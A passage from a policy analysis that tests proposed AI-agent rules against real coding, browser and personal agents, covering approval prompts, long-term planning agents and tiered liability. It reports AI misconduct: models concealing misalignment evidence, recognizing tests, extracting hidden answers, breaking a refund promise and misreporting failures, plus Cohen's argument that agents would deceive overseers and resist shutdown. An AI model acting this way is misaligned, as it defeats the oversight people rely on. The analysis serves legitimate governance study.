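Later figures show more people avoiding the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were extremely broad. For example, 43% of users let Claude run any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything.

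OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another, unrestricted copy of Codex.

A regulator therefore couldn't rely on the name of the mode. With a broad enough approval rule, the agent can act without asking even though the screen shows manual mode. The user may have written that rule in a file months ago and forgotten it.

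### Approving without reading

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of the approval prompts they received. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received.

An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers provides better evidence. While the testers worked on a coding task with Claude Code, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The share of testers who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

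The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have read less carefully than they would at work. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, and had a commercial interest in the result. But real users would have to be several times as careful as the testers to match the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier.

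If these results are even roughly right, a human-approval rule could make coding agents more dangerous, because it would prohibit a reviewer that catches most dangerous commands and require one that misses most of them. Anthropic makes a similar argument against such rules, saying that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety.

Automatic review also has gaps. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, which is the danger that motivates the ban. Such a model could write requests that look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. A human reviewer would have the same problem. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could gradually accustom an inattentive user to approving risky actions. They also point out that if an agent needs only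 a simple approval to start making money on its own, it is about as risky as one that needs none.

The usual reply is that approval at least leaves someone accountable. When a person has clicked "yes", a court knows whom to question, and people who know they could be questioned may read more carefully. GitHub's rule that a second person must approve Copilot's code works partly this way. Without any approval, the user can blame the model, its developer can blame the user's instructions, and the victim may have nobody to sue.

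This is a fair point, but the law can hold people accountable without requiring them to approve anything. The 1999 Act lets a contract stand even if nobody reviewed what the software agreed to. A statute could likewise make a company pay for any damage its agent caused, whatever mode it was in. Approval may even wrongly shift blame from the company that designed the prompts to a programmer who has just seen a hundred of them. Accountability also helps most with harm that somebody can pay for afterwards, which doesn't include a permanent loss of control over AI.

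Approval would probably work better if people were asked for it less often and for larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about design or taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A law could require a person to approve the plan and the finished result but leave the steps in between to the agent. Most coding agents could then stay on the market, but they would still decide much of what they do.

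### Who would break the law?

A regulator could judge the model, the product or the setting. Judging the model makes little sense under this criterion, because autonomy comes mostly from the harness. One API customer might show a language model's text to a lawyer, who decides what to do with it, while another might put the same model in an agent loop that sends emails all night.

Anthropic has little control over how customers handle approval in agents built with its software kit. If the customer doesn't choose a permission mode, the kit starts in manual mode and denies any call that needs approval, unless the customer has set up something to approve it. Anthropic explains that this can be a function in the customer's own program. The function might refer the call to a person, or it might be one line of code that approves every call. The regulator would have to read the customer's code to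 find out which.

When Anthropic used Claude to assess its customers' tool calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement incorrectly. If the model's developer were liable for every call made without human involvement, it would have to monitor its customers' systems closely or stop selling access.

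Judging the product puts the duty on whoever makes the harness, which is easier to enforce because few companies make them and those companies decide which modes exist. But it penalizes customers who would only have used the strict mode, and it does little about OpenClaw or the Codex command-line program, since users can edit the public code and remove the approval prompt.

Judging the setting is the most accurate option, but it would be very hard to enforce. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab switches from auto mode to manual mode in the middle of a session, so a programmer could switch between breaking the law and complying with it several times in an afternoon. The user is the obvious person to hold responsible. Claude Code's bypass mode already supports that view, because users who enable it for the first time see a warning with a request to accept responsibility for what Claude Code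 does without permission checks.

But often the user didn't choose the setting. An administrator can set the default mode for a whole company. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Companies can also build OpenAI workspace agents for their staff. These agents need human approval by default for actions that change something, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* notes that the agent's author can alter this. An employee could then break the law by typing an ordinary request into a tool their employer set up.

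It would probably be fairest to divide the duties, as traffic law does when it requires car makers to fit working brakes and drivers to obey the speed limit. The seller of the harness would be responsible for the modes it offers and its default mode. Whoever changed the setting, or wrote the function that approves every request, would be responsible for doing so. A developer that sold only access to a model would be liable if it knew what the customer was doing and kept providing access. The law would still need to specify which settings are permitted.

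### Verdicts by setting

A setting counts as permitted if a person must approve nearly every action that changes a file, runs a program or contacts another computer. It counts as prohibited if the product can take an action with serious effects outside its own workspace without a person's approval, even if another program approves it. Settings between these are unclear, because "a person decides" could mean that the person decides everything or only the most important things.

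Deep research and Kosmos fall in between because they search or run code without asking, but their reports have no effect until somebody acts on them. The AI Agent Index gives Comet a range that includes both agents that ask before consequential actions and agents that never ask. A user can let a dot take some actions without asking, and the rule would prohibit that setting if it let the dot email strangers.

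Counting each product once, in its default or recommended setting where it has one, two are prohibited, eleven are unclear and none is permitted.

| Product and setting | Who approves | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | A person, when the code is finished | 4 | Unclear |
| Claude Code, manual mode without broad exceptions | A person, for nearly every change | 2 | Permitted |
| Claude Code, auto mode (default) | A second model, and occasionally a person | 4 | Prohibited |
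| Claude Code, bypass mode | Almost nobody | Close to 5 | Prohibited |
| Codex, read-only | A person, for every edit and command | 2 | Permitted |
| Codex, asking for approval (default) | A person, for actions outside the workspace | 4 | Unclear |
| Codex, auto-review | A second agent, and occasionally a person | 4 | Prohibited |
| Codex, full access | Nobody | Close to 5 | Prohibited |
| Codex Cloud | A person, when the code is finished | 4 | Unclear |
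| Copilot's coding agent, default settings | A person, before workflows run and when the code is finished | 4 | Unclear |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | Depends on the user's settings | Varies | Unclear |
| Computer use (Anthropic) | Whoever or whatever the customer chooses | Varies | Unclear |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent, now ChatGPT Work | A person, for logins, bookings and purchases | 2 to 4 | Unclear |
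| Comet | A person for some actions, or nobody | 4 to 5 | Unclear |
| Deep research | Nobody during the search | 3 to 5 | Unclear |
| Kosmos | Nobody during the run | 4 to 5 | Unclear |
| Dots, asking before consequential actions | A person, including for every purchase | 4 | Unclear |
| Muse | A person, for actions such as purchases | 4 | Unclear |
| OpenClaw, ask mode | A person, for commands not on the approved list | 2 to 4 | Unclear |
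| OpenClaw, automatic mode (recommended for coding) | A reviewing program, and occasionally a person | 4 | Prohibited |
| OpenClaw, full mode | Nobody | Close to 5 | Prohibited |
| Control: code autocomplete | The programmer, for every suggestion | 1 | Permitted |
| Control: chatbot without tools | No actions to approve | 1 | Permitted |

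## Which products are long-term planning agents?

Of the thirteen products in the test sample, Muse, Dots, OpenClaw and Anthropic's computer-use product might be long-term planning agents of the kind this proposal would ban, though none clearly is. The other nine would be allowed because they plan only minutes or hours ahead on ordinary jobs. These classifications are based on the model and its harness as one system. If a regulator judged the model alone, all thirteen would be unclear, because the same model can fix a bug in one product and pursue a yearlong goal in another.

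### The proposal in *Science*

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose banning developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. The ban covers building, so it would apply before anyone had a product to sell. Their article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, appeared in *Science*, and its five authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

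They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards.

Michael Cohen, the lead author, summarized the argument in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A very advanced reinforcement learner is likely to be very good at maximizing its reward. Doing so means removing threats to the supply of reward, including people who can switch the agent off. Deceiving those people also helps protect the supply.

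The further ahead an agent plans, the more it gains by avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day, and after each day there is a 1% chance that people shut it down. It can expect about 6.8 units in a week. If it secretly cut the risk to 0.1%, it could expect about 7.0, so an agent that counts only the next week gains less than 3%. The same sabotage raises the expected reward from 97 units to 306 over a year, and from 100 to 1,000 with no time limit.

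The full argument, which Cohen developed with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, needs more assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Experimenting with its own inputs must not reduce its reward much, and a takeover must be possible. The agent also must not rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would bring high reward.

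Cohen thought this assumption about tampering was much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked. Cohen could not say what makes people different. A critic could argue that a language model might have picked up some of the same reluctance, because it learns first from human writing.

Cohen did not expect tests to show whether an agent would try to take over. A test that gave the agent a real chance to do so would be too dangerous to run, and an agent that recognized a fake chance would behave well until its release. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers about agents that were fooled without learning anything about an agent that was not.

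Results from 2026 strengthen this worry. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI had also reported that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that people had caught these problems, but would worry more if later models showed far fewer of them, because those models might have learned to hide them.

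According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in one test, and the later model Astra never did. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but a model that stayed within its target only because it recognized the test would get the same score.

### What is sufficiently capable?

If tests don't work, a regulator needs another way to decide which agents are dangerous. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that regulators should list the abilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and the kind of training needed to produce such an agent. Under his proposal, developers could not build planning agents with more resources than that.

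Training compute is the crudest measure of resources. Cohen suggested that it might be safe to exempt models trained with fewer than 10 to the power of twenty-something, or perhaps thirty-something, operations. That range includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but it also includes 10³⁵, which would exempt every model now in use.

Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. A perfect imitator of a human essayist writes about as well as the essayist, however much computing it uses. In 2024, language models still got most of their ability from imitating human text. Cohen counted any that had been trained on human ratings as reinforcement learners, but weak ones.

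That balance has since shifted. OpenAI names reinforcement learning as one of three research areas behind Astra, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits that method with the gains in coding and mathematics. By Cohen's standard, all thirteen products almost certainly run on reinforcement learners, and so did ChatGPT at its release in 2022. Code autocomplete may be the only product in the test trained purely by imitation. The training method therefore does very little to distinguish the products in the sample.

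### How far ahead do the products plan?

*Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an agent's planning horizon as how far ahead it looks when deciding what to do. A dog that comes when called expects a reward, but it probably doesn't act for rewards months away. A person may work hard now for a holiday next year.

On ordinary jobs, most of the sampled products plan only as far as the end of the task. Codex works toward passing tests, Comet toward a full shopping basket, and deep research toward a finished report. Kosmos keeps choosing what to investigate next, but each run ends within twelve hours. Muse is closer to a long-term planning agent because it also makes and follows plans for yearlong goals.

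A product can run for a year without planning a year ahead. OpenClaw can check an inbox every half hour without planning beyond the next reply, and a dot that finds a cheaper television plans only as far as the refund. Whether either plans over a long period depends on the goals its user sets.

Conversely, a product that finishes in minutes can produce a long-term plan. Someone who asks deep research how to save for retirement may get a plan covering thirty years. The definition requires an algorithm to produce and rank plans but not to carry them out, so answering this request fits it better than most of what dots do. Even a chatbot without tools can write a retirement plan. The word "designed" probably excludes both products from the definition, since their makers built them to answer questions of any kind.

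This draws a different line from the one between services and agents. Cohen and colleagues might ban a very capable version of the advisory services that Drexler favoured for strategic decisions, even though it would never act for itself.

Ordinary planning software is also a problem, because only the capability requirement keeps it legal. For example, a program that works out where to build power stations over the next twenty years is designed to compare thousands of plans and pick the best. Claude Code's plan mode, by contrast, shows the user a plan, but a regulator would have trouble proving that the model had preferred it to another.

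A regulator could instead define "long" by the period over which training rewarded the model. Cohen once proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and pursues only the reward from the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It has no reason to influence the outside world, because nothing that happens there can affect its reward before the episode ends. A coding agent rewarded in training for one task at a time would also have a short horizon by this definition. But unlike Cohen's agent, many coding agents can reach the internet while they work, and users can give them much longer goals than any they had in training.

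### METR's measure of task length

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, which measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

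METR (2026) also gives the horizon at other success rates p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks and 10% of the time on 360-hour tasks. An employer would care more about the 80% figure, but a regulator worried about a takeover should probably care more about the 10% figure, because one success would be enough.

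*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from 40 hours to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months. Any statutory limit set in hours of human work would soon cover many models.

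The figures are rough, though. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model estimated at 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92.

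The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

How evaluators score cheating can matter more than all of this. When METR tested Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden answers instead of doing the task. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A developer facing a ban would argue for the lowest figure. But for a law about agents that escape control, the ability to cheat is arguably more relevant than the ability to do the task as intended.

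Task length is also different from planning horizon, although the two are related. Bengio (2025), a co-author of the *Science* proposal, said in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that planning, especially over longer periods, was the largest remaining gap between leading models and people, and presented METR's task-length chart as a way to track it. METR excludes long jobs that are really many short ones, such as a thousand separate maths problems, so a model needs some way of keeping a long task on course.

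METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An engineer could spend a week on that without planning beyond the next fix, because nobody knows what the next problem will be. Choosing a pension takes an afternoon but requires thinking decades ahead. METR also warns that its time horizon is not the time an agent can run by itself, and that agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do. A law that treated a 40-hour time horizon as a 40-hour planning horizon would be using task difficulty to judge how far ahead an agent plans.

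### Running a simulated business

Tests with a simulated business come closer to measuring planning, because a decision can affect results much later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the startup Andon Labs had models run a vending machine, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it lost track of an order or acted as if a delivery had arrived before it had. One model tried to close the business and, when the fee continued, reported it to the FBI.

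A later version lasts a simulated year and scores the model on its final bank balance. That is close to a legal example of a "given goal over a long time horizon". In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximize the balance, promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. This is a small case of the deception that Cohen and colleagues predict. It doesn't prove the model planned a year ahead, because a shopkeeper can do well by reordering whatever is running low, and withholding a refund raises the balance immediately.

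### Do such agents exist yet?

In 2024 Cohen said that agents capable enough to need the ban did not yet exist. There is now a reasonable case that they do. Meta sells a product that takes on yearlong goals. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by early testers, found that Astra could stay coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. Forgetting its task may therefore no longer be what stops a model from following a long plan.

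Models also tamper with the source of their scores, as Cohen assumes they might. Sol looked for hidden test answers, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were also looking for answers.

However, the agents did all of this tampering for tasks that would soon end. Nobody has shown that an agent in the sample protects itself today to earn more next year. Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach such behaviour, because it works best when a computer can check success quickly, and a yearlong plan takes a year to produce one result.

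Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none useful, though Newsroom America reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had come "borderline above the bar". Choosing between long plans takes the same kind of judgement, since the results arrive too late to guide the choice.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. These results are good evidence that agents are unreliable at real work, but weaker evidence that they are safe, for the same reason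 that the 10% horizon matters.

METR judged in June that limited ability did more than good alignment to hold down the risk of catastrophic loss of control. On balance, agents that fit the definition now exist, since Muse makes and pursues long plans for a given goal, but there is no good evidence that any product could take over infrastructure and keep people from regaining control. As Cohen points out, such evidence might not appear until too late, which is why the proposal relies on training resources. If legislators set the compute threshold near the EU's, Muse could be illegal long before anyone showed that it was dangerous.

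### Verdicts

A product is permitted if it clearly fails at least one part of the definition in its ordinary use, and prohibited if it clearly meets every part. The nine permitted products are the same ones that pass the bounded-task criterion, because a short job usually needs only a short plan. The persistent agents move from prohibited to unclear.

Four undefined terms make the products hard to classify. "Long" could mean a day or a decade. "Designed" could refer to what the developer intended or to what the product can do when a user asks. "Sufficiently capable" has no threshold. "Algorithm" could mean the model or the whole product, and that choice could change every verdict in the table. Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots can all run on Astra, and OpenAI's launch page quotes a plan to build it into Devin. If a regulator ruled that Astra was a long-term planning agent, none of the four could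 use it, including the ones that only fix bugs and book appointments.

| Product | Plans it makes | How far ahead, in ordinary use | Verdict | Words that leave it unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Steps of a software job | Hours | Permitted | – |
| Claude Code | Steps of a software job | Minutes to hours | Permitted | – |
| Codex | Steps of a software job | Minutes to hours | Permitted | – |
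| Copilot's coding agent | Steps towards one proposed change | Minutes to hours | Permitted | – |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | Steps of a software job | Minutes to hours | Permitted | – |
| Computer use (Anthropic) | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | Unclear | "Designed", "long", "sufficiently capable" |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent, now ChatGPT Work | Steps of a web task | Minutes to hours | Permitted | – |
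| Comet | Steps of a web task | Minutes | Permitted | – |
| Deep research | A search plan | Minutes | Permitted | – |
| Kosmos | Lines of investigation | Up to twelve hours | Permitted | – |
| Dots | Errands and long-term goals | Minutes to months | Unclear | "Long", "sufficiently capable" |
| Muse | Errands and long-term goals | Up to a year or more | Unclear | "Sufficiently capable" |
| OpenClaw | Whatever its user's goals require | Depends on the user | Unclear | "Designed", "long", "sufficiently capable" |
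| Control: code autocomplete | None | The next few lines | Permitted | – |
| Control: chatbot without tools | Only those a user asks it to write | One answer | Permitted | – |

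## Is any product highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once?

Eleven of the thirteen products are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once if "high" means as good as an average worker. If it means as good as an expert, the answer is unclear for all thirteen. The proposal counts a model from early 2025 as expert-level, yet the best models of late 2026 fall short of what one research group expects from its staff. A developer can stay legal under this criterion by limiting any one of the three properties, so an always-on assistant could remain on sale if its intelligence were limited.

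### Three properties and tool AI

Aguirre argues that the gravest risks come from a combination of properties that are manageable separately. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superb at one task and useless for others. So far only people have all three properties to a high degree, which is why he thinks a machine that also had them could replace people completely. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* defines the strong form of each:

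| Property | When it is strong | Examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or someone can easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, the game-playing program MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
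| Intelligence | It matches experts on the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Aguirre uses "tool AI" for systems that stay under human control and are not highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He says a tool can still be dangerous, but he compares it to a chainsaw, which can't decide to attack as a pet tiger might. He expects tools to provide almost everything people want from AI. For example, biologists with excellent software could speed up medicine without an AI biologist. Developers could also combine several limited components into a powerful system that people can monitor, and he cites Drexler's services as one such design.

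Control in this scheme requires that people make the important decisions and that any autonomy come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that estimate. A mathematical proof could provide such a guarantee, for example by showing that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove simple properties like this for short programs, but proving them for a whole AI system is still a research goal.

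### Tiers, liability and exemptions

The regulatory tiers depend on how many of the three properties are strong:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
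| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, a kill switch nobody can remove, and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Over a cap on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. RT-3 is formally a licence with very demanding conditions, but it would work as a ban in practice because no maker in the sample appears to offer the required guarantee. In the verdicts, RT-3 therefore counts as prohibited and everything below it as permitted, although a company with an RT-2 product would still have a lot of paperwork to complete.

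The caps in RT-4 are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. Only an international agreement could lift them.

Regulation takes years, so Aguirre would change liability law first. Building or running a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Its developer would owe compensation for any harm, even if nobody could prove carelessness, as the owner of a wild animal does. All the companies responsible would be jointly liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order dangerous work to stop.

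Five exemptions would return a developer to the ordinary rules, under which a victim usually has to prove fault:

- The system uses little computing, at least ten times less than the caps.
- It is weak, meaning roughly below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks that its developer designed and trained it for.
- It is passive, so that even after modest changes it could do very little without direct human control.
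- It comes with a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

A developer could claim the computing exemption by providing credible estimates. The other exemptions would require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor.

The tiers measure intelligence by the tasks a model does best, while the exemption for weak systems measures it by the tasks the maker intends the system to do. If a company sells an appointment-booking assistant whose model can also do expert mathematics, a regulator applying the tiers could rate the product's intelligence as strong, while a court applying the exemption could rate it as weak. A legislator would have to choose one test, and the choice matters most for personal agents. Aguirre's example of a system that deserves lighter liability is a capable, trustworthy but limited personal assistant.

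### Autonomy across the sample

All thirteen products are highly autonomous. The coding agents qualify because they can run for a long time, and Claude Code's manual mode doesn't lower its score because users can easily switch out of it. Companies also give such agents a lot of freedom. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) reports a survey which found that businesses let agents change their code and live systems but cannot trace or quickly stop them. Palo Alto Networks, which ran the survey, sells security products, so it benefits from such findings.

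Browser agents qualify even if they ask for confirmation at the end of a task, and persistent agents clearly do. Anthropic's computer-use product also qualifies, because a programmer can easily add the agent loop. Deep research and Kosmos only write reports, but they qualify under the definition because they carry out many-step tasks alone.

Because the criterion counts what someone can "easily" make a system do, it could prohibit one of the controls, the chatbot without tools. GPT-4 was a safe counterexample when Aguirre wrote, since general models were mostly too unreliable to trust with complex actions. Today's models are much better at such actions, and OpenAI has published the Codex harness for anyone to copy. A chatbot built on a current model might therefore count as strongly autonomous even with every tool switched off.

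Aguirre anticipates part of this problem in a note, where he says it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make a chatbot safer by this measure, but customers would lose a lot of ordinary advice.

### A coding agent that does other jobs

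Generality is easy to score for most of the sample. Browser agents can attempt nearly any task on a website, and personal agents can work across a user's accounts. Deep research only writes reports, but on any subject, and GPT-4 counted as general although it too mostly produced text. Kosmos is harder to score because it covers many sciences but only analyzes data and reads.

Coding agents are the hardest group to classify. Their makers sell them mainly to programmers, and Aguirre lists "advanced coding assistants" as an example of tool AI. A company could reasonably say its coding agent is a narrow product for one trade.

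However, a coding agent's range of tasks is far from fixed and limited, because code can operate almost any software. A user can tell Claude Code to sort ten years of photographs, fill in an expenses spreadsheet or send a reminder to every customer who hasn't paid. The agent may write a program to do this, but the user wants the result and may never look at the program.

The underlying models are also general. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra, which Codex can use, for filling in forms, updating customer records, organizing calendars, analysing scientific data, and installing and testing software. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

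Some customers buy coding agents for this reason. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes how Claude Code led him to build an agent that works while he sleeps. He later went back to paying for Codex because he found Astra a generation ahead at using his computer. He is only one customer, and an enthusiast, but a regulator would struggle to argue that the product he bought does only one kind of work.

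A model in a coding agent may even be better at other professions than at programming. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

A harness can make a general model narrower. Copilot's coding agent comes closest to being narrow because it returns only a proposed change, so its generality is unclear. A stricter version that blocked every website and program the repository doesn't need might qualify as narrow, but it couldn't look up documentation or install a new component, which programmers often need to do. Devin, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build all give a general model a command line, so they score high on generality.

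These scores go beyond the coding function because Aguirre's definitions concern everything a system can do.

### An average worker or an expert?

Aguirre's essay uses more than one human standard for intelligence. "Human-competitive" AI performs a broad range of tasks at an average human level. In March 2025, he put OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in that class. "Expert-competitive" AI does most tasks as well as a human expert. Full AGI does roughly all intellectual work at or beyond expert level, without help.

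If the standard for high intelligence is an average worker, the leading models behind these products easily meet it. Eleven products are then highly autonomous, general and intelligent, so the rule would prohibit them. The status of Copilot's coding agent and Kosmos remains unclear because it is doubtful that they are general enough.

The tiers use the expert standard, and the evidence on that standard conflicts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been trying to automate its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

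*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. It explains that this is still a failure, because a person has to find and correct the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

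Newer models did better in November, but none of the six that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to rate their own output above better human work, which is a serious fault in an agent that has to decide when its job is finished.

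These results are good evidence that current models aren't expert employees, with two reservations. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, so the failures on every task partly reflect which tasks remain. Many human experts would also fail if they had to design graphics one day and plan AI research the next. A statute that covered only systems with expert performance at every task would not apply to any machine, and probably no person could meet that standard either.

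Models do better on some other tests. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Real jobs often involve working out what the task is.

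In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. Models' strengths are uneven even within technical work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

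A court would also consider the examples in the law. Aguirre names o3 as strong in intelligence, and current leading models are much more capable than o3. If the court relied on that example, it would prohibit the same eleven products as under the average-worker standard. If it instead required work that an expert's employer would accept without corrections, it would probably permit all thirteen. The text supports both readings, so the result under the expert standard is unclear.

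### A line that products drift across

Another problem with any definition based on degrees is that products can cross the line without anyone deciding to build something new. The best average rose from 65% to 82% between Epoch's October and November rounds. A company can put a better model into an existing harness, and customers may notice only that the agent makes fewer mistakes, so there would be no obvious point at which it became an expert.

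Aguirre accepts that greatly increasing a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two, which makes it difficult to keep a very capable product from having all three.

His answer is to combine liability with limits on computing. An unclear line makes a ban hard to enforce, but liability still works and may even deter more strongly, because the developer has to prove that a product qualifies for an exemption. A company that can't tell which side of the line its agent is on would risk unlimited claims by selling it, so it has a reason to remove some autonomy or narrow the product well before it reaches the line.

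Liability is the most persuasive part of the proposal as applied to large companies with money to lose. It does less about OpenClaw, which people run themselves. Courts would still have to decide what "expert" means, and would do so only after the harm had happened. Aguirre himself thinks liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks in the long run and wants regulators to take over.

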